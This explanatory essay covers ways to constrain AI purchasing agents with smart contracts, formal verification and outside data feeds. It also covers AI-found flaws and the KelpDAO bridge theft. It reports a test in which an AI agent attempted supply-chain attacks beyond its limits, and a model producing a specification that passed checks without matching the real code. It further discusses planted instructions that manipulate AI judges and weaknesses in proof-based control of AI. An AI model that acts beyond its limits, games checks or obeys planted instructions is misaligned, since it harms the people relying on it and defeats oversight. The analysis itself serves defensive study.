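People respond to incomplete incentives in similar ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two examples from economics. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation, and mechanics whose pay depends on completed repairs talk customers into repairs they don't need. In both cases, rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from what isn't. The purchasing agent could fail in the same way if the company judged it by the money it saved. The program would keep it under the cap, the savings target would push it towards the cheapest goods, and nothing would reward it for buying ladders that people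 can use.

AI developers still treat literal-mindedness as a problem to work on, although a boat race from 2016 can't show how today's models behave. In October 2026, OpenAI updated the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, to ask models to understand what people intend instead of carrying out instructions literally. OpenAI also said that current models do not yet fully meet the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. This is only indirect evidence, because OpenAI was referring to the whole document and gave no figure for how often models satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

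### The cost of precision

Sklaroff argued in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017) that vague contract terms save money. Two companies can agree to act in good faith without listing every form of bad faith, and pay for a precise interpretation only if they end up in court. They can also choose not to enforce what they wrote. A supplier that delivers two days late may lose nothing, because the customer values the relationship more than the penalty. Smart contracts remove both kinds of flexibility, because the parties must define every term beforehand and the program applies the penalty even if they would rather waive it.

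Sklaroff compares smart contracts to electronic data interchange, a technology from around 1970 that let companies exchange business documents between computers. Its advocates also expected it to replace paper contracts. It reduced some costs, but people still made the decisions and settled disputes informally. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), Sklaroff predicted that smart contracts would make sense only for the simplest transactions, where the parties can define performance fully or will never need to change the terms. Companies would keep a conventional master agreement for everything else.

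The spending cap passes this test, but "fit for purpose" does not. Whoever holds an upgrade key to a smart contract can make unplanned changes, so Sklaroff overstates the rigidity of these contracts by calling such changes impossible. But a purely code-enforced constraint is meant to exclude that person's discretion.

Grimmelmann argues that even code is ambiguous. In version 2.7 of the programming language Python, 3/2 equals 1 because the program discards the fraction. In version 3.7, it equals 1.5. If the company turned its weekly cap into a daily one by writing 10000/7, the agent could spend $1,428 a day under the old version and about 57 cents more under the new one. Neither answer is wrong, because the meaning of the code depends on which version people have agreed to use, and they can agree on another.

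This matters more on a blockchain, where users acting together can change what every program does. The DAO's terms, for instance, referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", and after the fork that phrase could refer to either of two chains. But a company that chooses one version of Python and stays with it can mostly ignore the problem. Grimmelmann accepts that a program running on a given system has a far more definite meaning than most ordinary language, and that smart contracts can be useful without being perfectly unambiguous. The larger problem for the purchasing agent is that a clear program may enforce something the company doesn't want. Even a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can't show that the specification was right.

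### Translating law into code

Wiles tried to turn rules written in English into executable code and published the results, including the mistakes, in August 2026. Wiles used a formal language that distinguishes what a person must do, what a person may do, and what counts as, for example, an employee or an adult. In January 2024, Wiles had GPT-4 translate four short legal statements into this language, corrected the errors found at the time, and accepted all four translations. While preparing the paper, Wiles found that three were wrong.

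| Rule in English | What the accepted code did |
|---|---|
| Anyone who is not wearing a tie, or who is blond, must leave the room | Ordered everyone out, including a dark-haired woman in a tie |
| Every man must run | Worked, but treated whoever it was applied to as a man without checking |
| If a manager must do something, the manager's secretary must write it down | Never checked whether the person was a manager |
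| A satellite must stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station | Measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude |

None of the three faulty programs crashed. GPT-4 had written four tests for the first rule, and three of them happened to expect the answer that the program always gave. For the third rule, GPT-4 noted beside one test that Dave was not a manager, so his secretary should have no obligation. The program imposed one anyway, and neither GPT-4 nor Wiles noticed. The fourth program would count two spacecraft 400 kilometers apart as touching if one were directly above the other.

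Four statements, one session and one judge can't establish an error rate, and GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026. A current model might well get all four right. The experiment does show how a careful reader can miss a mistaken translation, because the code ran and its output looked sensible. Wiles recommends that models draft translations and people check them against test cases, but the tests need checking too, because in another part of the project they were wrong even though the rules were right.

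That part concerned an imaginary robot guard dog, Fluffy, whose contract required it to "stop" anyone who came within 100 meters of the house at night. A program can check the distance and the time, but Wiles concedes that the code leaves open whether "stop" means warning people, blocking their way or knocking them down. A better translation wouldn't fix this, because the English contract hadn't settled it either.

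### Models that read the rules themselves

The alternative is to leave the rule in ordinary language and have the model interpret it. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) notes that legal scholars long assumed computers could not understand laws, so programmers would have to translate a few of them into code. Leading models can now read and reason about laws with some reliability, so the article proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, above all in government work, even when their users order them.

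This is more demanding than avoiding punishment. *Law-Following AI* contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. But the proposal doesn't require perfect obedience. It gives priority to basic criminal, constitutional and injury law, and would sometimes let an agent take an action it believes might be illegal. Human employees often have to do the same because the law is frequently unclear.

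AI companies have moved in a similar direction. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, which sets out the values it wants them to have. The document mostly favors cultivating a model's judgement over giving it clear rules and decision procedures, because rules can fail to anticipate a situation. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals instead of handing them rigid checklists. The constitution keeps some absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons, as Azar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

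OpenAI's Model Spec now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The Model Spec still ranks instructions. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

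Even the absolute prohibitions in these documents depend on training, so they are not code-enforced constraints. A company can also use a separate program to block certain actions by the model, but then it again has to write a rule that a program can apply.

The purchasing agent's constraints would suit its work much better if the model understood "fit for purpose." It could then check how high the shelves are before ordering a ladder, or recognize a flooded warehouse as an emergency and ask for permission to exceed the cap. Nobody would have to foresee either situation when writing the rule.

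In exchange, the company can no longer tell in advance exactly what the agent will buy. Anyone can add up the week's payments to work out whether the payment program will allow a $9,000 order. But whether the model will consider a ladder suitable depends on its training, the information it has, and perhaps how persuasively the seller describes the ladder. Even after the purchase, two sensible people may disagree about whether it broke the rule.

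A longer rulebook in ordinary language doesn't necessarily help. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Difficult cases are where a company would most like to predict what its agent will do.

Somebody also has to answer for the agent's judgement. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that the documents consistently make users responsible for whether the output is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to check output for "accuracy and appropriateness". As with a contract that demands good faith, a person has to decide what such terms mean in a particular case.

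The company can combine the two approaches by letting the model judge the ladders and having the payment program enforce the rolling cap. The model then can't spend more than $10,000 in any seven days through that program, even if its judgement fails completely. That is still about $520,000 a year, so the company still needs the model to judge well. A purely code-enforced cap would also stop the model from buying the pump, even if it correctly recognized the flood.

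## Checking that the program does what the rule says

Suppose the company has settled on the rolling cap. Whenever the purchasing agent requests *p* dollars, the payment program adds *p* to the past week's total, *S*, and pays only if the sum is at most $10,000. A competent programmer could write this check in a few lines, but it could still allow $12,000 in payments in one morning.

### Two requests at once

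The agent has spent nothing this week. It orders shelving and a forklift battery at the same moment, for $6,000 each, and the company's server handles the two requests in parallel.

| Step | Request for the shelving | Request for the battery | Paid out so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program reads the week's total, $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | The program reads the week's total, $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 + $6,000 is under the cap, so the program pays and adds $6,000 to the total | | $6,000 |
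| 4 | | $0 + $6,000 is under the cap, so the program pays and adds $6,000 to the total | $12,000 |

The program did each sum correctly, but the total it had read was out of date by the time it paid for the battery. Twenty such requests could cost the company $120,000. The agent doesn't have to be malicious to cause this, because placing orders together is often efficient. The DAO lost its ether through a related flaw, since its program paid before updating the balance.

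The programmer repairs the program by making it check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step, so nothing can happen in between. When the program reaches the battery, it then finds $6,000 already reserved and refuses the payment. Even this repair is easy to get wrong. If the bank sends a payment some days after the program approves it, the reservation has to count until seven days after the money leaves. Otherwise, a $10,000 payment approved on Monday but sent on Saturday would stop counting the following Monday, and another $10,000 could go out two days after the first.

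### What tests and audits can show

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can prove that something is wrong, but passing it shows only that the program worked in the case tested. The company could send the faulty program ten thousand requests one after another, and it would handle all of them correctly, because the flaw appears only when requests overlap with the right timing.

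Programmers can test many more cases by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. But the payment program doesn't crash when it overspends. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

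In an audit, specialists read the code and look for ways to abuse it. An auditor who understands the cap can ask what happens when two requests arrive together. But that is a problem only if the server handles more than one request at a time, and auditors may read the payment code without checking how the server runs it. *AI is making software harder to secure*, by Runtime Verification, a firm that sells formal verification, argues that audits miss flaws in such "seams between components" because developers rarely write down what one part assumes about another.

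Missed flaws can be expensive. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a blockchain trading application, because of an error in how its code rounded numbers, as Xiao, Killian and colleagues recount. Several security firms had already audited the code. Euler Finance, a lending service that had also been through several audits, lost about $197 million in March 2023, although the attacker later returned most of it. These cases show that an audit can't establish that a contract is safe, but measuring how much audits reduce the risk would require knowing how many audited and unaudited contracts have survived.

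A company can also ask an AI model to look for flaws, but if one model finds none, that is weak evidence that the program has none. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo had three models scan the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's. A developer who used a single model and fixed everything it reported would have left many of the other issues unfixed.

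### What a proof would have to show

Formal verification shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just a sample. Someone writes the specification, a person or an AI constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and a computer checks the proof step by step. Tolmach and Klaus note in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has such a proof for about 8,700 lines of code.

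For the purchasing agent, the specification would have to be something like this:

*For every set of requests, however they overlap, and at every time t, the payments sent in the seven days up to t add up to no more than $10,000.*

The repaired program meets it. Let *R* be the total of all reservations that still count. *R* can rise only in the indivisible step, which first checks, for a new payment of *p* dollars, that *R* + *p* ≤ 10,000, so *R* never exceeds 10,000. Every payment sent in the past seven days is still part of *R*. Therefore

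payments in the past seven days ≤ *R* ≤ 10,000.

The same argument fails for the original program, because the total can change between the check and the payment. Someone trying to prove that program correct would get stuck at the step that lets it overspend.

A weaker specification would be that *the program approves a payment only if the payment plus the total it has read is at most $10,000.* The original program satisfies this, even though it still loses the company $12,000. It read a total of $0 before each of the two $6,000 payments, so both times the sum was $6,000. A computer would confirm the proof, and a busy reviewer might accept the specification because it looks like the cap.

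Blockchain engineers have had to prove a property much like the stronger one. If a network accepts transactions before running them, an account may be able to pay the fee for either of two transactions but not both. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a design in which accounts keep a reserve for fees, with an exception that lets some accounts spend from it. The engineers proved that any transaction the network accepts can still pay its fee when it runs. The proof was about a model of the design and took four person-weeks of manual work in July 2025. The engineers now expect that AI agents could do more than 95% of that work.

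### Provable contracts

In the examples so far, people prove a program correct before they use it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose demanding proofs from the AI itself while it works. Their provable contracts generalize smart contracts from payments to physical devices such as drones, laboratory machines and the chips that run AI. A provable contract works as follows:

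1. People state the rule in a formal language that a computer can check.
2. The AI proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action obeys the rule.
3. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. The AI may write the proof, but it may not write the checker.
4. If the proof is valid, secure hardware carries out the action. If it isn't, nothing happens.

A DNA synthesis machine, for instance, would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe metacontracts, which govern how people may create or change other contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

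An ordinary purchase doesn't need a proof, because the payment program can do the addition itself. Proofs become useful when a rule is hard to check directly. Suppose the agent rewrites the payment software to make it faster. Nobody can test every combination of requests on the new version, but the agent can attach a proof that the software still respects the cap. The company can then install it without trusting the agent or understanding the code.

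This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. An AI may have to search an enormous number of possible proofs, but Omohundro points to a complete checker for one formal language that is only 708 lines long. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The AI's goals don't matter either, because even a very intelligent system can't prove something false from true assumptions. That is an advantage over training, because AI agents in tests sometimes act outside the limits set for them, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026).

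Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is probably the only way to control very powerful AI. Because computers have a finite number of states, they infer from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find.

For a computer that the mathematics describes completely, the argument is right. Either some reachable state breaks the rule, or listing every reachable state would in principle prove that none does. But most of the properties people care about also involve the world outside the computer. If such a property can't be proved, Gödel's theorem implies only that it fails in some world consistent with the assumptions, which may not be the real one. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every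 system without one will fail.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by a larger group that included both men, described a broader range of guarantees. Such a guarantee requires three things, each of which can be wrong: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks one against the other.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a system, and the real system may behave differently. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and warns that a proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". For a spending cap, a more likely problem than new physics is that someone proves the strong specification for a model in which requests arrive one at a time, while the real server handles them in parallel.

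AI systems make mistakes like this. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced one from the appendix of an earlier paper. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications written by leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

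Verifiers can narrow this gap by using a fixed, tested procedure to translate the code into mathematics, or by proving theorems about the machine instructions that the computer will run. Something will still lie outside the model. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) recounts how someone used Claude to attack a program that its developers had proved correct with Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. The application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, which is good evidence for the proofs. But the attack did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

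The specification may also fail to capture what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification give an example in which researchers asked an AI to formalize a false piece of algebra: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI's version added the assumption that *x* is a whole number, but no whole-number power of 3 equals 5. The false statement became provable because, in logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption. Similarly, a specification that assumed the purchasing agent's requests never overlap would make the faulty payment program provably correct.

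Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people should keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. Omohundro suggests that AI could translate existing manuals and textbooks into formal rules, but formal versions tend to be 4 to 10 times as long as the originals, so people would have a lot to review. Runtime Verification argues that writing a specification is useful in itself because it exposes hidden assumptions. This argument is convincing for the spending cap, since anyone who writes "however they overlap" has already thought of the problem. Writing a specification helps much less with "fit for purpose", and no proof about the program can establish that a supplier's delivery report is true.

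Finally, somebody has to trust the checker and the machine it runs on. Kleppmann points out that the checker is small and itself verified, which makes it almost impossible to slip an invalid proof past it. But a checker also accepts without proof any statement its users declare as an axiom. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a published verification of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, and separated what its developers had proved from what they had assumed, which included the consistency of the computer's memory. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the verification researcher Bhargavan (2026) recommends that developers publish exactly what they verified, against which specification, and what they assumed.

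Securing the hardware is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that their system's security depends on the hardware that checks the proofs, since anyone who can alter it can make it act without a valid proof. They propose chips that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, but they list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

Proof is still useful despite these objections, because it lets people focus their doubts on a specification, a model, a checker and a machine instead of on every line of the program. But anyone who calls the result a guarantee should also say what it depends on.

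### Proofs for software people already use

Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was the labor it required. The proof for seL4 took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and repaired hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed.

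Each proof started from an existing fuzz test, which tries many inputs. Claude instead proved that the test program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries and assume a modeled processor and operating system on which each program does one thing at a time. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

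Proofs of this kind would not have caught the double payment, because paying $12,000 isn't a crash and the flaw appears only when the program does two things at once. Anthropic and Theorem set out to rule out crashes and succeeded on a scale that would have been impractical a few years earlier, but the purchasing agent needs a proof about its payments.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can also help to prove more specific properties. Its agents verified the software library behind the Signal messaging protocol, working from the machine instructions themselves. They proved, among other things, that the protocol authenticates the people communicating and keeps the initial exchange of keys secret. People guided the writing of the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved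 version. About 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, so people have to trust roughly one line for every 250 that the computer checks. The purchasing agent's payment program would be far simpler than Signal, so expense is no longer a good reason to leave it unproved.

### How well AI finds flaws in smart contracts

Attackers can use AI too. It is easy to measure how well this works on smart contracts, because their code is often public, they hold money, and researchers can simulate a theft without touching the real blockchain.

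Xiao and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten AI models broke 207 of them in simulation. Some models' training data might have included the older attacks, so the researchers also looked at attacks that happened after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced 13 of 20 such attacks. They then ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, which allowed $3,694 in simulated theft. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 each.

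AI models quickly became better at exploiting flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) presented a benchmark of 117 serious flaws. The best model exploited 72.2% of them, compared with 31.9% for a model released about six months earlier, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*. The models were worse at defense, with best scores of 45.6% for detecting flaws and 41.5% for repairing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

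Other researchers doubted these numbers. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws the benchmark labeled highly severe weren't exploitable in practice. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) tested five agents on 22 real incidents and gave them six hours for each. None produced a profitable attack. The agents often failed to understand how a contract depended on others, or couldn't put the necessary steps together.

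By June, stronger models were exploiting real cases. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested models on 541 of them, with safety filters switched off where possible. The best model detected 56.4% of the flaws and scored 0.44 on the benchmark's measure of exploitation. The best repair score was only 21.3%. The three benchmarks use different cases, so their scores don't form a single trend, but the June results show that March's result of zero was not a lasting limit. Developers have released more capable models since June.

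Repairs are difficult partly because they have to stop the attack without blocking ordinary users. One model in *CyberChainBench* blocked 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs passed, because the rest broke the contract for ordinary users. Similarly, a payment program that refuses every request will never spend more than $10,000 a week, but it will also prevent the company from buying ladders.

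### When nobody can repair the code

The same imbalance exists outside blockchains. Runtime Verification describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a script to have a model look for flaws in programs that people had reviewed for decades. The model found 500 severe ones. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, so the danger grows more slowly than the count, but the people who maintain software can't keep up with the discoveries. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by May 22, 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, but developers had incorporated only 97 fixes.

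Developers of ordinary software can work through a backlog of known flaws, and a company can switch off a dangerous program in the meantime. An immutable contract can never be fixed. Publicly warning users about a flaw can even make matters worse, because the warning also tells attackers where to look. Xiao and colleagues found two new flaws, and what happened next depended heavily on luck. In one case, the developers didn't respond, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners. In the other, the researchers found no way to contact the developer, and four days later an attacker independently used the flaw to take about $1,000.

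The longer a contract is in use, the more likely an attacker is to find a flaw in it. If a contract has one serious flaw and there is a 2% chance each month that an attacker will find it, the chance that one will within five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Better models raise the monthly chance, and scans cost around a dollar each, so attackers can recheck every contract whenever a new model comes out. Because its code stays the same, a contract that was safe enough against attackers in 2025 may no longer be safe in 2030. Some flaws also do damage without a theft, such as the one that froze the Parity wallets.

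Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may no longer have to depend on racing to patch the next flaw, because AI can now help prove that flaws are absent. This argument is strongest for code that nobody can change. More capable attackers don't weaken a valid proof as long as its assumptions hold. But the company would also be unable to correct its specification. If it proved only the weaker property about the purchasing agent and then gave up the power to change the program, every pair of badly timed orders could exceed the cap. Before giving up that power, the company would need people who hadn't written the specification to search for payments that satisfy the specification but break the rule.

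## Connecting the rule to facts outside the program

A program can meet its specification and still make a wrong payment if the records it relies on are false. Suppose the company tells its payment program to release $900 to a supplier once a ladder reaches the warehouse. The program can't observe the loading dock, so it reads the delivery record. If someone enters "delivered" while the ladder is still in a shop across town, the program pays. A proof of its code wouldn't reveal the error, because the code is supposed to pay when the ladder is marked "delivered".

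A correct program that acts on a false input enforces the wrong result, which is known as the oracle problem. Smart contracts can't avoid it by fetching outside facts directly, because every computer on a blockchain has to get the same answer when it reruns a program. The program can therefore use only what the chain already records, and somebody has to put outside facts there.

In April 2026, thieves stole about $292 million by feeding one false statement to a program that worked correctly. The statement was about an entry on a public blockchain, and checking such an entry is far easier than checking whether a ladder suits a warehouse.

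### How KelpDAO's bridge was meant to work

KelpDAO, or Kelp, takes deposits of ether, pledges them to help secure Ethereum in return for income, and gives depositors a token called rsETH as a receipt. Some holders wanted to use rsETH on other blockchains with lower fees, but one blockchain can't read another's records. Kelp therefore ran a bridge. When someone moved 10 rsETH from Ethereum to a blockchain called Unichain, a contract on Ethereum locked the 10 tokens and a contract on Unichain created 10 copies. To bring them back, the holder destroyed the copies, and the Ethereum contract released the originals. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) gives the condition that should always hold:

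rsETH locked on Ethereum ≥ rsETH created on all other chains.

The Ethereum contract can't detect whether anyone has destroyed copies on Unichain. It relies on messages sent through LayerZero, a system for communicating between blockchains. Each application that uses LayerZero chooses one or more verifiers, services that watch the sending chain and sign a message if the event it reports happened. For messages from Unichain, Kelp required a signature from only one verifier, the bridge's oracle, which the company LayerZero Labs ran.

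### The message that nobody sent

The verifier also depended on outside facts, which it got from servers that hold copies of Unichain's records. Some of these servers belonged to LayerZero Labs and others to outside providers. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers exploited this dependence. On March 6, they tricked a developer into downloading software that gave them access to the developer's computer. By April 18, they had altered two of the company's servers to send false answers to the verifier and true ones to the company's monitoring tools. They also flooded the outside servers with traffic, so the verifier fell back on the two altered ones. The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike attribute the attack to North Korea.

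About an hour after the flooding began, the altered servers falsely reported that someone on Unichain had sent 116,500 rsETH back to Ethereum. No copies had been destroyed, but the verifier signed the message, and the Ethereum contract released 116,500 of the 116,723 rsETH it held. The bridge numbers its messages, and Aave points out that Unichain had sent only 307 when Ethereum accepted number 308. Anyone who compared the two public records could have spotted the forgery.

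The thieves never obtained the verifier's secret key, so the signature was genuine, and the contracts on Ethereum handled it as their programmers intended. OpenZeppelin notes that none of the project's audits had covered the choice to use a single verifier.

Formal verification of the contract would have left the same gap. An engineer could have proved that the contract releases tokens only for messages with a valid signature, and this remained true throughout the theft. Users needed a contract that releases tokens only when someone has destroyed the same number elsewhere. Nobody can prove that about Kelp's contract without assuming that the verifier's statements are true.

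### How the loss reached Aave

The thieves deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH, worth about $221 million, with Aave, a lending service run by smart contracts. They borrowed about $193 million against this collateral, almost all of it in ether. The stolen tokens were genuine originals, and Aave's contracts valued them at the usual price. But the copies on other chains had lost most of their backing, and somebody would have to bear that loss.

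If Kelp spread the loss over all holders, each rsETH would lose about 15% of its value. Aave had let some users borrow as much as $95 against $100 of rsETH. That collateral would then be worth $85, leaving the lenders $10 short even if they sold all of it. Aave estimated the total shortfall at $123.7 million in this case, and at $230.1 million if holders on the other chains bore the whole loss. After some of the stolen funds were frozen on the Arbitrum blockchain, Aave cut the estimates to $62.4 million and $162.5 million, assuming that Kelp got the frozen money back.

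Two days after the theft, borrowers had taken nearly all the ether in Aave's pools on five blockchains, leaving less than $20 in each. Lenders who had never owned rsETH couldn't withdraw their ether. Aave reported that its contracts and oracles worked as designed, but also warned that the price oracle might keep supplying the old value of rsETH until someone updated it.

### The dispute over blame

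A day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) called it "a direct consequence" of Kelp's decision to use a single verifier, against LayerZero's repeated advice. Kelp answered on April 20 that it had used LayerZero's documented default. According to Unchained, Kelp added that the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024 and that LayerZero had never specifically recommended a change there.

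Kelp published a longer rebuttal on May 5. In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader reports that Kelp cited data showing that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active applications had the same single-verifier minimum. Kelp also published screenshots in which a LayerZero employee appeared to approve the setup. LayerZero responded that Kelp had begun with several verifiers and "manually downgraded" to one. Unchained reported that the independent researcher Banteg couldn't prove which setup Kelp had started with, but observed that LayerZero was now criticizing its own default.

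On May 8, LayerZero (2026) apologized for its communication and admitted that letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions had been a mistake. In its full report ten days later, LayerZero still maintained that Kelp had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Kelp's setup allowed a single false signature to empty the contract, and LayerZero Labs' compromised servers caused its verifier to produce one. Even if Kelp did downgrade, nearly half of LayerZero's applications had chosen or accepted the same setup, and LayerZero Labs had been willing to sign for Kelp. The company admitted in May that it hadn't monitored what its verifier was securing.

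### More sources, deposits and delays

The obvious remedy is to consult several verifiers, which works best when they fail independently. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of fooling any one verifier in a given year. If the verifiers fail independently, the chance of fooling two is 0.25%, and of fooling three about 0.01%. If all three get their facts from the same server, the chance is still 5%.

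LayerZero now refuses to act as any application's only required verifier. Its verifier must also consult several data sources that differ in provider, hosting and location. Kelp moved to a competitor, Chainlink, which requires at least 16 independent operators to validate cross-chain messages, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*.

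Adding more sources helps only if the program responds safely when some of them are unavailable. LayerZero Labs' verifier used outside servers as well as its own, but when the outside ones stopped responding, it kept operating without them. A stricter verifier would have refused to sign. Attackers could then have halted the bridge by flooding the servers, but they couldn't have robbed it that way. Several sources can also report the same accurate but misleading fact. If a trader briefly pushes up a price, as happened at Mango Markets in 2022, every accurate price feed will report the inflated number.

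Another remedy is to make reporters put down a deposit that they lose if they report something false. Let *G* be what a reporter gains from a lie, *D* the deposit, and *q* the chance that someone exposes the lie. If the reporter keeps the gain either way, lying is unprofitable on average only when

*q* × *D* > *G*.

If a warehouse clerk could pocket $900 by recording a false delivery and had a 50% chance of being caught, deterring the clerk would require a deposit of more than $1,800. Deterring a verifier from stealing $292 million would require a deposit of more than $292 million, even if the verifier were certain to be caught.

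A deposit also works best against reporters who lie, whereas LayerZero Labs' verifier was deceived. The threat of losing a deposit would have given the company more reason to protect its servers, and the money could have compensated some victims. But a deposit wouldn't have deterred the thieves, because it wasn't their money. Someone must also decide whether a report was false. *EigenLayer DVN* (Lemauf and Esau, 2025) audits a system for penalizing verifiers in which anyone who requests a penalty must also post a bond. The bond discourages baseless accusations, but it can't establish whether an accusation is true.

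Delays give people time to object before the program acts. If Kelp's contract had waited a day before releasing a large sum, someone could have noticed that message 308 had no counterpart on Unichain. Kelp did react in time to stop a second false message, for another 40,000 rsETH, by freezing the recipient's address. (Kelp says that it blocked two further forged transactions, while Aave's report describes one.)

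A limit on how much can leave in a given period has a similar effect. If the contract had released at most 5% of its balance per day, the thieves would have gotten about $15 million on the first day. In Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026), forum users suggested limiting how much people can borrow in each time slot to allow time to freeze the market. COIN360 reported that Ethena, another token issuer, credited rate limits and a higher verification threshold with protecting it from similar exposure. The program can enforce such a limit by itself, but the limit only slows a theft unless someone is watching and has the power to stop it. It also delays honest users who want to move a lot of money.

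A contract can rely less on reporters when the fact it needs is recorded on another blockchain. The sender can supply a validity proof, which is mathematical evidence that the other chain's records contain the event, and the receiving contract can check it. Such a proof cannot establish facts about the physical world, such as whether a ladder is safe to stand on.

### Letting an AI judge the work

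Most rules worth imposing on an AI depend on facts that no program can read directly. A program can check that an AI agent answered a customer, but not whether the answer was dishonest or harmful.

Tomašev and colleagues propose using a second AI as the oracle. When an agent finishes a task, this AI judge checks the work against the smart contract's constraints and returns a verdict of pass or fail. The contract then pays or withholds the money accordingly. If the purchasing agent chose a ladder too short for the warehouse shelves, the judge could reject it.

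The judge helps with interpretation more than with observation. It can work out that six-meter shelves require a long ladder, but it relies on someone's report or a photograph for the length of the ladder that arrived. If the supplier lies about it, even a perfect judge will reach the wrong verdict.

The supplier can also try to influence the judge through its product description, which the judge has to read. Tomašev and colleagues warn that attackers can plant instructions in web pages and databases for AI agents to follow. They say that judges would need protection from manipulation, and that independent bodies should provide the judges and test their performance strictly. The contract would then rely on those bodies as well as on its code.

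### How often AI judges are wrong

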